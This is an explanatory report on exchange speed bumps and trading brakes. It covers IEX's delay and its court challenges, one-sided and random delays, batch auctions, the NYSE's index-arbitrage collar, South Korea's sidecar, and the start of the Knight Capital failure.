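IEX designed the delay for pegged orders, whose prices follow the market automatically. A midpoint peg, for example, stays halfway between the best bid and the best offer across all US exchanges. Suppose these are $10.00 and $10.02, and an investor has a midpoint peg on IEX to buy at $10.01. Prices on the other exchanges then fall to $9.98 and $10.00. The investor's order should drop to $9.99, but IEX's computer needs a moment to receive the new prices and recalculate. A trader whose order reaches IEX before it does so can sell to the investor at $10.01 and buy the shares back elsewhere at $10.00.

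Signals take between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to Judge Rosenbaum (2026) in the federal appeals court ruling *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*. The times in this invented example fit that range.

| Microseconds after the price change | Without the delay | With the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A fast trader sends IEX an order to sell at $10.01 | The same |
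| 190 | The order reaches IEX and trades at $10.01 | The order reaches IEX's entry point and the delay begins |
| 220 | News of the price change reaches IEX | The same |
| 250 | IEX recalculates, too late | IEX lowers the investor's bid to $9.99 |
| 540 | | The trader's order comes out of the delay and finds no bid at $10.01 |

The trader gains only a cent a share but takes very little risk. Rosenbaum cites an estimate by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority that latency arbitrage costs investors around $5 billion a year in one part of the world's securities markets. Market makers without the fastest systems protect themselves by widening their spreads or offering fewer shares, so latency arbitrage also costs investors who never trade with an arbitrageur.

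### What skips the delay

Most of the delay comes from distance. Orders enter IEX's network in Secaucus, New Jersey, and pass through 61,625 metres (about 38 miles) of optical fibre coiled up in a box. They then travel on to the trading computer in nearby Weehawken. Light takes roughly 300 microseconds to get through the coil, and the rest of the journey brings the total to 350. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of* (2016), the order that approved IEX as an exchange, describes what goes through the coil:

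| Message | Goes through the coil? |
|---|---|
| Traders' new orders, changes and cancellations | Yes |
| Trade confirmations that IEX sends to traders | Yes |
| IEX's own data feed | Yes |
| Price data from other exchanges to IEX | No |
| IEX's reports to the public price feed | No |
| IEX's repricing of pegged orders | No, because this happens inside the trading computer |

The delay works because price data from other exchanges doesn't go through the coil. If it did, the data and the trader's order would be delayed equally. In the example, the order would still reach IEX first, after 540 microseconds, and the data showing the fall would arrive after 570.

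Ordinary limit orders did not have this exemption in 2016. If a trader fixed an order's price at $10.00, IEX could not change it. The trader had to send a cancellation through the same coil as a fast trader's incoming order, and whichever entered the coil first still reached the exchange first. The SEC therefore acknowledged that the delay appeared to give these orders no protection.

The delay on outgoing messages instead lets a trader who buys shares on IEX send orders to other exchanges before sellers there learn of the purchase from IEX's data feed and raise their prices.

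### The fight over approval

IEX had used the coil since 2013 as a private trading venue, and it applied to become an exchange in August 2015. The application mattered to its competitors because of the 2005 rule against trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. That rule protects only prices that are available immediately and automatically. If IEX's prices qualified despite the delay, other exchanges would have to avoid trading at worse ones.

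The SEC received 474 comments. Many asset managers supported IEX. The exchange operators NYSE, Nasdaq and BATS criticised parts of its plan, as did trading firms including Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading.

One of their objections led IEX to change the plan. IEX sent orders it couldn't fill to other exchanges, and it had intended to let this routing service skip the delay, while brokers who offered the same service would have had to go through the coil. In February 2016, IEX redesigned its system so that its own router faced the same delay.

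Opponents also argued that the exemption for pegged orders would encourage traders to hide their orders. Pegged orders on IEX are hidden from other traders, whereas displayed orders help the public see what a share is worth. IEX replied that displayed orders would still trade ahead of hidden ones at the same price.

The Modern Markets Initiative, a trade group, pointed out that the delay could also hurt ordinary investors. In the example above, the seller might be a pension fund that sent its order before the price changed. Because IEX lowers the bid while the order is in the coil, the fund gets $9.99 instead of $10.01. The fund does worse than it would on an exchange without the delay, but the price it misses was already out of date. One opponent put the delay's cost to traders at $400 million a year for Nasdaq activity alone. The broker Themis replied that this figure counted brief price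 movements that follow any trade.

The hardest legal question was whether a delayed price could count as immediately available. In 2005, the SEC had interpreted "immediate" as ruling out any intentional device that delayed the response to an order. On 17 June 2016, the day it approved IEX, the SEC revised this reading in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Automated Quotations Under Regulation NMS*. The new reading allowed an intentional delay if it was too short to impair fair and efficient access to an exchange's prices. The SEC's staff considered delays of less than a millisecond short enough because, according to Katten's *SEC Approves IEX as a National Securities Exchange*, orders already face delays of that size when they travel between exchanges.

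Markets Media reported that IEX accused its opponents of defending a business model that put speed above investor protection. WatersTechnology's *Slowdown Showdown* found that exchanges that had objected were soon planning similar delays. In 2017, the NYSE introduced the same 350-microsecond delay on NYSE American, a smaller exchange, but removed it in 2019.

### Moving orders before the price changes

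IEX also uses a formula to detect signs that a stock's best bid or offer is about to change. When there are such signs, IEX turns on a signal for that stock for two milliseconds. At first, the signal affected only certain hidden orders. In 2020, the SEC let IEX use the signal for a new type of displayed order called D-Limit.

Suppose a trader places a D-Limit order on IEX to buy at $10.00, and bids at that price start to disappear from other exchanges. The signal switches on and IEX lowers the bid, usually by one cent. By the time a fast trader's order to sell at $10.00 comes out of the coil, the bid is at $9.99.

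A D-Limit order moves when IEX forecasts a price change, whereas an ordinary pegged order moves after the market price has changed. If the forecast is wrong, the bidder may miss a purchase at $10.00, and a seller who saw that bid may have to find another buyer. In 2016, when critics warned that repricing displayed orders would turn firm prices into "maybe" prices, the SEC answered that IEX would reprice only hidden orders. D-Limit weakened that answer because it can reprice displayed orders too.

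Citadel Securities challenged the approval in court and lost in July 2022. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Walker (2022) relied heavily on data showing that the signal was on for an average of 0.007% of the trading day, or about 1.64 seconds, yet 24% of trading against IEX's displayed orders took place in that time. In other IEX data, the signal was on for longer, between 0.026% of market hours in January 2020 and 0.125% in March, with similar shares of trading. Even in March, trading against displayed orders was about 175 times as fast while the signal was on as its average rate for the day.

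Citadel argued that such bursts could be ordinary trading, because a large order sent to many exchanges at once uses up their waiting orders and could itself trigger IEX's signal. The court thought it more likely that fast firms were timing their orders to these moments. It noted that traders with large orders could avoid the problem by sending IEX's portion slightly earlier, so that all the portions arrived at the same time.

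The concentration of trades is strong evidence that the signal identifies moments when prices are changing. It is weaker evidence of who is trading then, because heavy buying or selling often causes the price change. The court didn't have to decide who was trading, only whether the SEC's conclusion was reasonable and supported by substantial evidence.

Citadel also argued that a delay affecting 24% of displayed trading could not be trivial. Walker replied that these trades mostly harmed the market and were more like a surcharge on other traders. The court accepted that D-Limit was more narrowly targeted than a one-sided delay the SEC had rejected at a Cboe exchange.

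### Did trading become cheaper?

IEX introduced exchange trading in stages, in alphabetical order by ticker symbol. The most useful study of IEX, Hu's *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018), compared stocks that had already moved to the new exchange with stocks still waiting to move. A company's ticker symbol has little to do with how costly its shares are to trade, so this is a much better comparison than one between stocks whose traders chose IEX and the rest.

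Hu, then an SEC economist, found that trading costs fell on average, and fell more in stocks that had traded heavily on IEX when it was a private venue. Adverse selection, the loss market makers suffer by trading with someone who has newer or better information, also decreased. An effective defence against latency arbitrage should have this effect.

Price discovery improved on average, but in stocks that had traded heavily on IEX, one price move became a better predictor of the next, which can mean that prices were taking longer to absorb news. In Markets Media's *SECs Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality*, Hu concluded that IEX's hidden orders did not appear to have made the market less transparent, which counts against the rival exchanges' warning.

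The study does not isolate the effect of the delay, because IEX already had its coil as a private venue. The main change in 2016 was that IEX became an exchange whose displayed prices other venues had to respect. Hu suggests that this change reduced the risks of trading across several exchanges at once, so the fall in costs may be due as much to IEX's new status as to the 350-microsecond delay. One commenter proposed a pilot to the SEC in 2016 that would have measured the effect of protecting IEX's prices, but IEX had not applied for one and the SEC did not consider it.

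Theoretical models also give reasons for caution. *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging* (Aldrich and Friedman, 2018) modeled the delays at IEX and NYSE American and found that a delay can lower transaction costs but typically raises the cost of queuing for a trade. *Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021) showed that a longer delay can even increase fast traders' demand for speed.

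IEX has nevertheless attracted more trading. IEX reports that it handled 4.3% of all US share trading and 8.6% of trading on exchanges in the third quarter of 2026. Trading in its displayed orders was more than five times its June 2024 level. Traders evidently find the exchange useful, but its fees or other features may be part of the reason.

### The same idea in options

IEX opened an options exchange on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the company that settles its trades. An option is a right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. US exchanges list about 11,000 stocks and funds but around 1.5 million options. When one share's price changes, a market maker may have to reprice hundreds or thousands of options, and faster traders can exploit any price it hasn't yet updated.

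The new exchange uses the same 350-microsecond delay. Its software monitors quotes on 11 other exchanges for signs that an option's price is about to move against a market maker. If the market maker has opted in, IEX then cancels or reprices the market maker's outdated quote.

Citadel also challenged this exchange in court. Its lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). Only market makers get the protection. IEX removes their outdated quotes if they would lose money on them, but leaves the quotes in place if they have become more profitable. Citadel also objected that brokers can't avoid IEX, because they must send orders to whichever exchange displays the best price.

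The appeals court rejected the challenge in May 2026. Rosenbaum accepted that the rule treats market makers differently but found this fair. Market makers supply more than 99% of the waiting orders in options and have to keep quoting continuously. The SEC expected them to offer better prices and larger quantities once they had less to fear from latency arbitrage, which would benefit everyone who trades with them.

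There was less evidence for this than for the stock exchange. The SEC relied mainly on its experience with stocks and on comments from trading firms. One market maker reported spending at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to faster traders. Another said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. These firms stood to gain from the new exchange, just as Citadel, which handles about 30% of US stock options volume, stood to lose.

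IEX estimated that the protection would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, but up to 0.2% for some options. Citadel wanted the SEC to use its audit trail of US trading to check how many ordinary investors' orders would be affected at those times. The court held that the SEC didn't have to do this analysis, especially within the 90 days it had to decide. The exchange's first months of trading should give a better idea of whether market makers offer better prices.

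### Why the delay would not stop a cascade

The delay briefly postpones the sales in a cascade but doesn't prevent them. A chain of 100 automated reactions, each waiting for the one before and passing through the coil, would take only 35 milliseconds longer, about a seventh of the time a person needs to press a button.

D-Limit could also lower bids during a fall in prices. Each time the signal predicts a lower price, IEX moves D-Limit bids down, which protects the bidders but doesn't support the price. In March 2020, when share prices were falling steeply, the signal was on for nearly five times as much of the day as in January. But market makers may be more willing to keep bidding in a turbulent market if they know IEX will move their bids in time. How often the signal was on can't show which effect was stronger.

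## How have fast traders responded to other order delays?

Fast traders have kept much of their advantage under most order delays, but have had to use it differently. When TSX Alpha, a Toronto exchange, delayed only orders that would trade immediately, fast market makers used the extra time to cancel their offers before large investors could reach them. Random delays reward traders who send the same order several times. Batch auctions, which gather orders and match them together, remove most of the reward for being first, but researchers disagree about whether trading became cheaper or more expensive when Taiwan stopped using them in 2020.

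Delaying every message by the same amount would barely affect a race between traders, because whoever was ahead would keep the same lead. IEX's delay protects pegged orders only because IEX reprices them without the delay.

### Delaying only the orders that would trade at once

A one-sided delay applies to orders that would trade immediately against an order already in the book. Cancellations of waiting orders are not delayed, so a market maker with an outdated bid gets a head start in withdrawing it. Economists argued for this design in VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps*, saying that some fast traders anticipate other people's trades and so profit from information they did nothing to produce.

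On 21 September 2015, TSX Alpha began delaying most incoming orders by a random time between 1 and 3 milliseconds. "Post-only" orders, which never trade on arrival, could skip the delay for a higher fee if they were for at least 500 shares.

Suppose three exchanges, including Alpha, each display 1,000 shares for sale at $20.00, and a pension fund wants all 3,000. Its broker sends an order to each exchange at the same moment. Two trade immediately, but Alpha delays the third. Half a millisecond later, a market maker on Alpha sees the two trades, guesses that another order is on its way and cancels its offer. When the delay ends, the shares are gone. The broker could offset a fixed delay like IEX's by sending the delayed order early, but it can't precisely offset a random one.

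Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that this happened on a large scale. Before the change, traders whose orders used up everything available at the best price obtained 85% of the shares that Alpha displayed. Afterwards they obtained 34%.

In stocks where orders of 500 shares or more were exempt from the delay, orders of exactly 500 shares rose from 0.6% of cancellations to 62%. Traders were evidently placing the smallest orders that would avoid the delay.

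Alpha also changed its fees that day, and regulators stopped requiring brokers to respect its prices. To isolate the effect of the delay, the researchers compared Alpha with CX-2, an exchange with nearly the same fees and no delay. Displayed shares vanished only slightly more often on Alpha than on CX-2 when Alpha's book held no exempt orders, but about 64 percentage points more often when it did. This is strong evidence that the exemption caused the quotes to vanish.

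The benefits of Alpha's delay, which was meant to protect market makers from faster traders, went mainly to market makers who could react within a millisecond. On CX-2, fast market makers earned about half a cent a share more than slow ones. On Alpha they earned 1.6 cents more, and the slow ones did worse than on CX-2.

### Did other exchanges pay for it?

The orders that Alpha's market makers avoided went to other exchanges. Market makers' losses to better-informed traders fell by 0.69 cents a share on Alpha and rose by 0.21 to 0.31 cents on the three other exchanges in the study. Market makers on those three exchanges widened their spreads. The researchers estimated that the best available spread across all four exchanges, which had averaged 3.47 cents, widened by 0.24 cents.

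Alpha's market makers had a good reason not to use their protection to offer better prices, because whoever alone offers the best price receives the first order, with no earlier trade elsewhere as a warning. Alpha matched the best price 60% of the time before the change and 36% afterwards, and it was almost never the only venue offering that price.

Canadian regulators and central bank researchers reached a different conclusion about the wider market. The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) found no evidence that the redesign affected market-wide trading costs. An effect of a quarter of a cent is hard to separate from other influences on spreads in those months. In favour of the higher estimate, Chen, Foley and colleagues found that the increase was concentrated in stocks with thin order books, where the ability to cancel is most valuable. Similar fees adopted earlier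 by three exchanges, without a delay, had no consistent effect of this kind.

There is much less doubt that quotes on Alpha vanish. Wealth Professional's *TSX Alpha is under scrutiny from Australian academics* quotes an executive at the broker BMO Capital Markets as saying "that is what it was designed to do". Four years after the change, Citadel Securities calculated that large orders still missed 70% to 80% of the volume quoted on Alpha, compared with 20% to 30% elsewhere. Citadel was campaigning against a similar delay in the United States at the time, but its figure is close to the earlier one.

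Investors could adapt too, by sending small orders only to Alpha. Such orders give fast traders no warning, so they should usually trade. Alpha's share of trading dropped from nearly 15% to about 4% in the first week. Markets Media later put its average share at 5.4%, but Alpha had found a group of users for whom the delay did little harm.

### The American argument about fairness

The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed a one-sided delay of 350 microseconds that would have exempted approved market makers in return for meeting stricter quoting requirements. SEC staff approved the plan in October 2017, but the commissioners put it on hold eight days later. It never won final approval. The consultancy Greenwich Associates believes this was largely because other exchanges would have had to respect Chicago's quotes even though the delay disadvantaged one group of traders.

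In June 2019, Cboe proposed a longer delay for EDGA, one of its smaller exchanges. News from Chicago's futures market takes about 4 milliseconds to reach New Jersey by microwave and 7.75 by ordinary optical fibre, so a trader with a microwave link gets it about 3.75 milliseconds before a market maker who uses fibre. To cancel that lead, EDGA would have waited up to 4 milliseconds before processing orders that would otherwise trade immediately. Brokers would have been free to ignore its quotes.

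The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) records supporters' arguments for the rule. They called it fair because anyone who placed a waiting order would get the same protection. They argued that market makers deserved this protection because they take risks that benefit everyone else, and that long-term investors would not notice a 4-millisecond delay. Cboe added that a "truly symmetric delay would do nothing to protect investors' orders".

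Opponents objected that market makers would get a free option to back out of prices they had advertised. A pension fund might see 1,000 shares on offer and find none when its order arrived. The rule did not require market makers to offer better prices in return. The opponents were an unusual alliance. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump* lists among them a leading high-speed trading firm, the fund manager BlackRock, and groups representing mutual funds and hedge funds.

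The SEC rejected the plan in February 2020. Its most telling objection was that the delay was too long. Cboe had chosen 4 milliseconds to offset the head start of traders using microwave links from Chicago, but most stock exchanges are in New Jersey, much closer to EDGA. Market makers would have had ample time to see a trade on another exchange and cancel their quotes before the rest of the order reached them, as they did on Alpha. The delay would also have covered every stock, including those with no connection to Chicago futures.

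The SEC found that Cboe had failed to show that EDGA's delay wouldn't harm investors, but it didn't find that the delay would harm them. It gave the Canadian studies little weight because Alpha's delay was random and shorter.

Among derivatives exchanges, Eurex in Germany introduced a one-sided delay for some share options in 2019, and ICE Futures proposed one for gold and silver futures that year. The vanishing-quote problem may be smaller in these markets when a contract trades mainly on one exchange, because market makers then see fewer trades elsewhere that could signal a large order is coming.

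### Random delays and the value of extra copies

If each order is delayed by a random amount of time, the fastest trader no longer always wins. Currency trading platforms tried this first. ParFX started in 2013 with 14 founding banks and holds every order, change and cancellation for 20 to 80 milliseconds, according to Markets Media's *ParFX grows volumes in spot market*. EBS, an established rival, instead collected orders for a short period and shuffled them, according to FX Markets' *EBS to consider latency floor extension within weeks*. FX Markets' *EBS rolls out randomisation across the board* reports that EBS extended the system to ten currency pairs after a six-month trial in two.

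A trader can beat a random delay by sending several copies of an order, if each copy gets its own delay. Suppose every delay between 20 and 80 milliseconds is equally likely. One order waits 50 milliseconds on average. If a trader sends n copies, their release times divide the 60-millisecond range into n + 1 gaps, which are equal on average, and the fastest copy comes out at the end of the first gap:

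expected wait of the fastest copy = 20 + 60 / (n + 1) milliseconds

| Copies sent | Average wait of the fastest copy | Chance of beating a rival who sends one copy at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 ms | 50% |
| 2 | 40 ms | 67% |
| 5 | 30 ms | 83% |
| 10 | 25.5 ms | 91% |

If each trader sends one copy of an order, a trader who is a millisecond faster than a rival wins only 52% of the time, whereas in an ordinary queue that trader would always win. The random delay therefore reduces the value of speed, but sending a second copy helps far more than being a millisecond faster. If both traders send ten copies, the platform has to process ten times as many messages, and speed regains some of its value, with the faster trader winning 58% of the time.

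Sending copies of an order is risky if more than one of them can trade, because the trader may buy or sell several times the intended amount. The tactic works best when all the copies target a single outdated quote that only the first copy can take.

There is little public evidence of how often traders send redundant copies of an order. Melton, in *On Fairness in Continuous Electronic Markets*, reports that traders did this on a real trading venue, and cites a 2014 presentation by CME Group. CME had no deliberate random delay, so the traders were probably exploiting small variations in how long its computers took to handle an order. Such variations are common. In about 4% of the London races that Aquilina and colleagues timed, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the first losing one.

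Some traders had the means to send duplicate orders. Euromoney's *EBS announces new trading rules to create fairer marketplace* reported that some fast funds had up to 80 connections to EBS, which then limited them to one per region. The article doesn't say that the funds used these connections to send duplicates.

### Rules against copies and decoys

Thomson Reuters Matching, another currency platform, introduced a delay in June 2016 that makes it useless to send copies of an order. Melton, who designed it for the company, describes it in *Market Mechanism Refinement on a Continuous Limit Order Book Venue*. The first order to arrive starts a three-millisecond timer, and the platform collects all competing orders until the timer runs out. It then draws a random sequence of traders, takes the oldest order from each, and repeats the sequence for any orders left.

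Suppose trader A sends three orders, B sends two and C sends one, and a random draw ranks the traders B, A, C. The platform handles one order from B, one from A and one from C before anyone gets a second turn. A's chance of going first is one in three, however many copies A sends.

This design could also have encouraged a fast trader to send a decoy order just before a scheduled release of government economic figures, starting the timer early and leaving slower traders less time to respond to the news. But the decoy uses up the trader's turn in the first round, so the trader's real order goes behind that of an equally fast rival. The platform also keeps separate timers for immediate buying, immediate selling, and each price at which traders place waiting orders, so a decoy at an unrealistic price can't start the timer for a valuable trade.

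Shuffling also caused trouble for market makers. If a market maker's cancellation goes into the same draw as five orders aimed at its outdated quote, the cancellation has only a one in six chance of coming first. An EBS executive described this problem in Euromoney's *FX industry divided on randomization* and said that EBS was moving to give cancellations priority. Thomson Reuters never delayed cancellations. Both platforms ended up with a partly one-sided delay, which again lets a market maker withdraw a quote while someone else's order is waiting.

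Melton wrote that users had received the system well, although he was describing his own invention. The Full FX's *Has the Randomisation Experiment in FX Succeeded?* reports that random delays did little to stop a slide in market share. But market share measures commercial success, and a platform could make trading fairer and still lose customers who preferred speed.

### Matching everyone at once

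In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue that exchanges should stop handling orders one at a time and instead hold frequent batch auctions, perhaps every tenth of a second, with all trades in each auction made at a single price.

Suppose ten equally fast firms see bad news at the same instant, and one of them has a bid in the order book at $10.00 for shares now worth $9.90. That firm tries to cancel its bid while the other nine try to sell to it. Because the exchange processes messages one at a time, the bidder has a one in ten chance of cancelling in time. It has to charge a wider spread to cover such losses, even though no other firm is faster or better informed.

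In a batch auction, the bidder usually has time to cancel before the next match. If it doesn't, the nine sellers compete on price. A seller asking $9.95 will lose to one asking $9.91, so the price falls towards $9.90. The bidder pays that price, so it loses very little.

Batching also makes tiny speed advantages nearly worthless. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, being a tenth of a millisecond faster matters only if the faster order catches an auction that the slower one misses. If news arrives at a random moment, this happens about one time in a thousand. Speed may still matter at the deadline, though. Melton points out that traders have an incentive to hold back their orders until just before a batch closes.

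In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim predicted that batching would make mini flash crashes less likely by increasing the number of waiting orders. Batching would also slow a cascade much more than IEX's coil does. If each reaction has to wait for the result of the previous auction, a chain of 100 reactions takes about ten seconds with auctions every tenth of a second. The coil adds only 35 milliseconds to the same chain.

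If only one exchange switched to batch auctions, it would face practical difficulties. Markets Media's *Batch auctions combat HFT* reported doubts about how a batch exchange would work alongside continuous ones, where prices keep moving between auctions. In US stocks, a tenth of a second is also a hundred times the delay SEC staff considered short enough for a protected price. Melton says many exchanges earn a large part of their income by selling faster access.

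### What investors might save

In nine weeks of London message data from 2015, Aquilina and colleagues found that a typical race was worth only about £2 to the winner, and that in about a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. The six most active firms did 80% of the taking in races but provided only 42% of the orders taken, so on balance they gained at the expense of everyone else.

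The researchers estimated that races cost other trading about £5.30 for every £100,000 traded. The spread cost the average trader just over £30 on the same amount. Eliminating the races would cut that cost by about 17%, if market makers passed on the whole saving. This estimate of what batching could achieve is based on a market that didn't use it.

Taiwan provides a more direct test. Its stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. It had been the only major market to run auctions all day, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*.

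Academic economists using difference-in-differences found that the change made trading more expensive. Displayed liquidity fell considerably, and market makers lost more to better-informed traders, as the theory behind batch auctions predicts. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), however, reported that spreads narrowed and the quantity available in the order book more than doubled, with a four- to fivefold rise in the most liquid stocks.

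Taiwan switched during the Covid-19 crash, and its main index fell 3.7% on the first day, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable. The economists' method can allow for this only if the pandemic affected Taiwan's stocks and the comparison group in the same way. The academic result deserves more weight because Citadel makes its money in continuous markets. It also agrees with an experiment by Aldrich and López Vargas, cited in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), in which batch auctions improved liquidity. But Taiwan's auctions were 50 times as far apart as the ones Budish and his co-authors suggested, so they may be a poor guide to how the faster version would work.

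## Can a brake stop the machines and let people keep trading?

Since 1988, exchanges have at times restricted trading programs while letting everyone else keep trading, but this has had little effect on volatility. The NYSE cut one kind of program trading by more than two-thirds on turbulent days, yet share prices kept following futures prices by other means. Limits on a single firm's orders have a clearer purpose, to stop a faulty program before it does much damage. At Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, those limits were missing or too loose.

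These are the nearest market precedents for slowing AI systems alone, because people's orders keep flowing.

### A collar on index arbitrage

The first such rules dealt with program trading, the computerised buying or selling of many stocks at once. After the crash of October 1987, many people blamed program trading for spreading the fall from the futures market to shares. One early remedy, nicknamed the sidecar, diverted program orders into a separate queue for five minutes after a sharp fall in S&P 500 futures. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that the United States dropped the sidecar in 1999, after the SEC found that such halts could undermine price discovery.

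The NYSE's Rule 80A, which lasted longer, put a "collar" on index arbitrage from July 1990. In index arbitrage, a trader buys whichever is cheaper, index futures or the underlying shares, and sells the other. Once the Dow had fallen 50 points from the previous close, arbitrageurs could sell S&P 500 stocks only on a rising price. Suppose a stock trades at $50.00 and then at $49.99. Anyone else can sell at $49.99 or less, but the arbitrageur must wait for a buyer at $50.00. The arbitrageur's program can still sell, but it can't push the price down. A 50-point rise restricted arbitrageurs' buying in the same way. The collar ended when the market closed, or earlier if the Dow returned to within 25 points of the previous day's close.

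Like the first market-wide halts, the collar had a trigger fixed in points. The trigger was 50 points, which was about 2.4% of the Dow in 1988 but less than 0.7% by October 1997. The collar came on nine times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2007). A year has only about 250 trading days, so the collar must often have come on more than once a day. The NYSE switched to a 2% trigger in 1999, and the collar came on only once in 2004 and 2005 combined.

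### Smaller steps in the same direction

In *Another Day, Another Collar*, Overdahl and McMillan (1997) studied 39 occasions between 1990 and 1993 when the collar took effect in the middle of the day. They compared the 90 minutes before and after each one with 27 similar moves from before the rule existed. The table gives their averages for falling markets. Volatility is the typical size of a one-minute price change, in hundredths of a percent.

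| | Before the 50-point fall | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Index arbitrage sales, with the collar | $124 million | $45 million |
| Index arbitrage sales, no collar | $100 million | $130 million |
| Volatility of share prices, with the collar | 3.55 | 2.34 |
| Volatility of share prices, no collar | 3.05 | 3.90 |
| Volatility of futures, with the collar | 6.48 | 7.64 |

Without the collar, arbitrage sales grew by 30% after the market fell. With it, they dropped from $124 million to $45 million, which was 28% of the roughly $161 million they would have reached had they also grown by 30%. Arbitrage purchases in rising markets were also 28% of the expected amount. Arbitrage that firms carried out for customers almost stopped.

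Compared with the earlier days, share price volatility halved in falling markets and dropped by nearly a fifth in rising ones. But some of this reduction came from prices adjusting more slowly. Share prices closed about 13% of any gap with futures in a typical minute before the collar came on, and about 7% afterwards. At those rates, half of a gap takes nine minutes to close instead of five. A small fall was also more likely to be followed by another. A price that drops in many small steps looks less volatile from minute to minute than one that drops at once, though the investor loses the same amount. Futures were no less volatile, and the cost of trading shares, measured by the spread, hardly changed.

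The stock and futures markets stayed linked even though most of the arbitrage between them had stopped. Overdahl and McMillan thought that market makers were probably watching the futures price and changing their own quotes without waiting for arbitrageurs. Investors who wanted to sell could also compare the two markets and choose the one with the higher price. Rule 80A restricted neither practice, so information could still pass between the markets.

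Later studies agree that the collar had little effect but disagree on whether it had any. Goldstein (2015), in *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets*, found a small but statistically significant drop in volatility, larger in rising markets than in falling ones. *NYSE Rule 80A restrictions on index arbitrage and market linkage* concluded that the collar did not stop volatility in futures from spreading to shares.

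None of this work shows traders relabelling their arbitrage to escape the collar. The effect of a tax in South Korea looks more like relabelling. 박, 이 and 우, in *증권거래세 과세에 따른 프로그램 매매 행태의 변화 분석*, found that when the government began taxing share trades by Korea Post, a major arbitrageur, index arbitrage shrank sharply across the market, while other program trading grew considerably. The same strategies may have reappeared in another category, or different traders may have moved in.

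The NYSE repealed the collar in October 2007. It argued that markets were as likely to turn around with the collar as without it, and that the rule singled out one of the many strategies traders now had. The SEC had made a similar point in 1999, adding that restricting index arbitrage might disconnect two markets whose prices should match.

### South Korea's five-minute stop

South Korea introduced its own sidecar in 1996 and still uses it. If futures on the KOSPI 200 index move at least 5% from the previous close and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program sell orders after a fall, or program buy orders after a rise, for five minutes. Individual investors' ordinary orders still go through, and futures trading continues. The KOSDAQ version requires a 6% move in futures and a 3% move in the index.

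Sidecars were rare until recently. The KOSPI had three in 2025, according to 박's *올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (2026). 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026) reported that it had 62 in 2026 by 25 November, more than the 60 of the previous 24 years combined. The KOSPI and KOSDAQ both triggered the sidecar again on 4 December, according to 이데일리's *코스피·코스닥 동반 매도 사이드카…5~6%대 급락 중* (2026).

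Of the first 49 sidecars on the KOSPI this year, 24 stopped programs from buying during rallies and 25 stopped them from selling during falls, according to an August column in 이데일리. There had been nine market-wide halts by then, so most of the falls that set off a sidecar did not lead to a halt. This is weak evidence that the sidecar works, since many 5% falls would stop short of the 8% that triggers a halt anyway. On 28 and 29 July, selling continued after the sidecar until the whole market halted.

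Critics told Lee that the sidecar may have its own magnet effect, and that orders pile up during the suspension and flood in afterwards. Im (2026) adds in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that the trigger responds the same way to a real threat to the market and to a brief imbalance caused by one large program trade.

The academic evidence leans against the sidecar in its present form. *Programs trades and trade regulation* used Korean intraday data and found that imbalances between buying and selling cleared more effectively when programs could trade freely. At least some programs were supplying liquidity when it was scarce, and the sidecar stopped them too. 박, 엄 and 장 (2007), in *한국주식시장에서 사이드카의 역할과 재설계*, compared real sidecars with moments when the rule might have applied but did not. The sidecar affected index arbitrage much more than other program trading, so they questioned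 whether it should cover both.

The same three researchers also found a benefit. In trading data from 1999 to 2004, 박, 엄 and 장 (2009) found that spreads narrowed after a sidecar in stocks that programs had been buying, which suggests that traders were less worried about dealing with someone better informed. But the sidecar had no measurable effect on spreads in stocks under selling pressure, where investors would most want help.

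Korea Exchange, which runs both markets, defends the sidecar on narrower grounds. It told 박 that the purpose is to keep a shock in futures from spreading to shares, and that it would consider changing the sidecar but not abolishing it for now. By that standard, the sidecar isn't necessarily useless if the market keeps falling. The American experience still gives reason for doubt, because Rule 80A restricted arbitrage for much longer than five minutes at a time and the shock spread to shares anyway.

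### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A brake on a whole class of programs restricts the useful ones along with the harmful ones. A brake on one firm can be more selective, if it works in time. That kind of brake did not work in time at Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, on 1 August 2012. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what went wrong.

Knight's routing software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm had rewritten part of it for a new NYSE service that began that morning. The new code reused a flag, or on-off setting, that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg used a count of the shares already traded to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

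In late July 2012, a technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders without registering that they had been filled.

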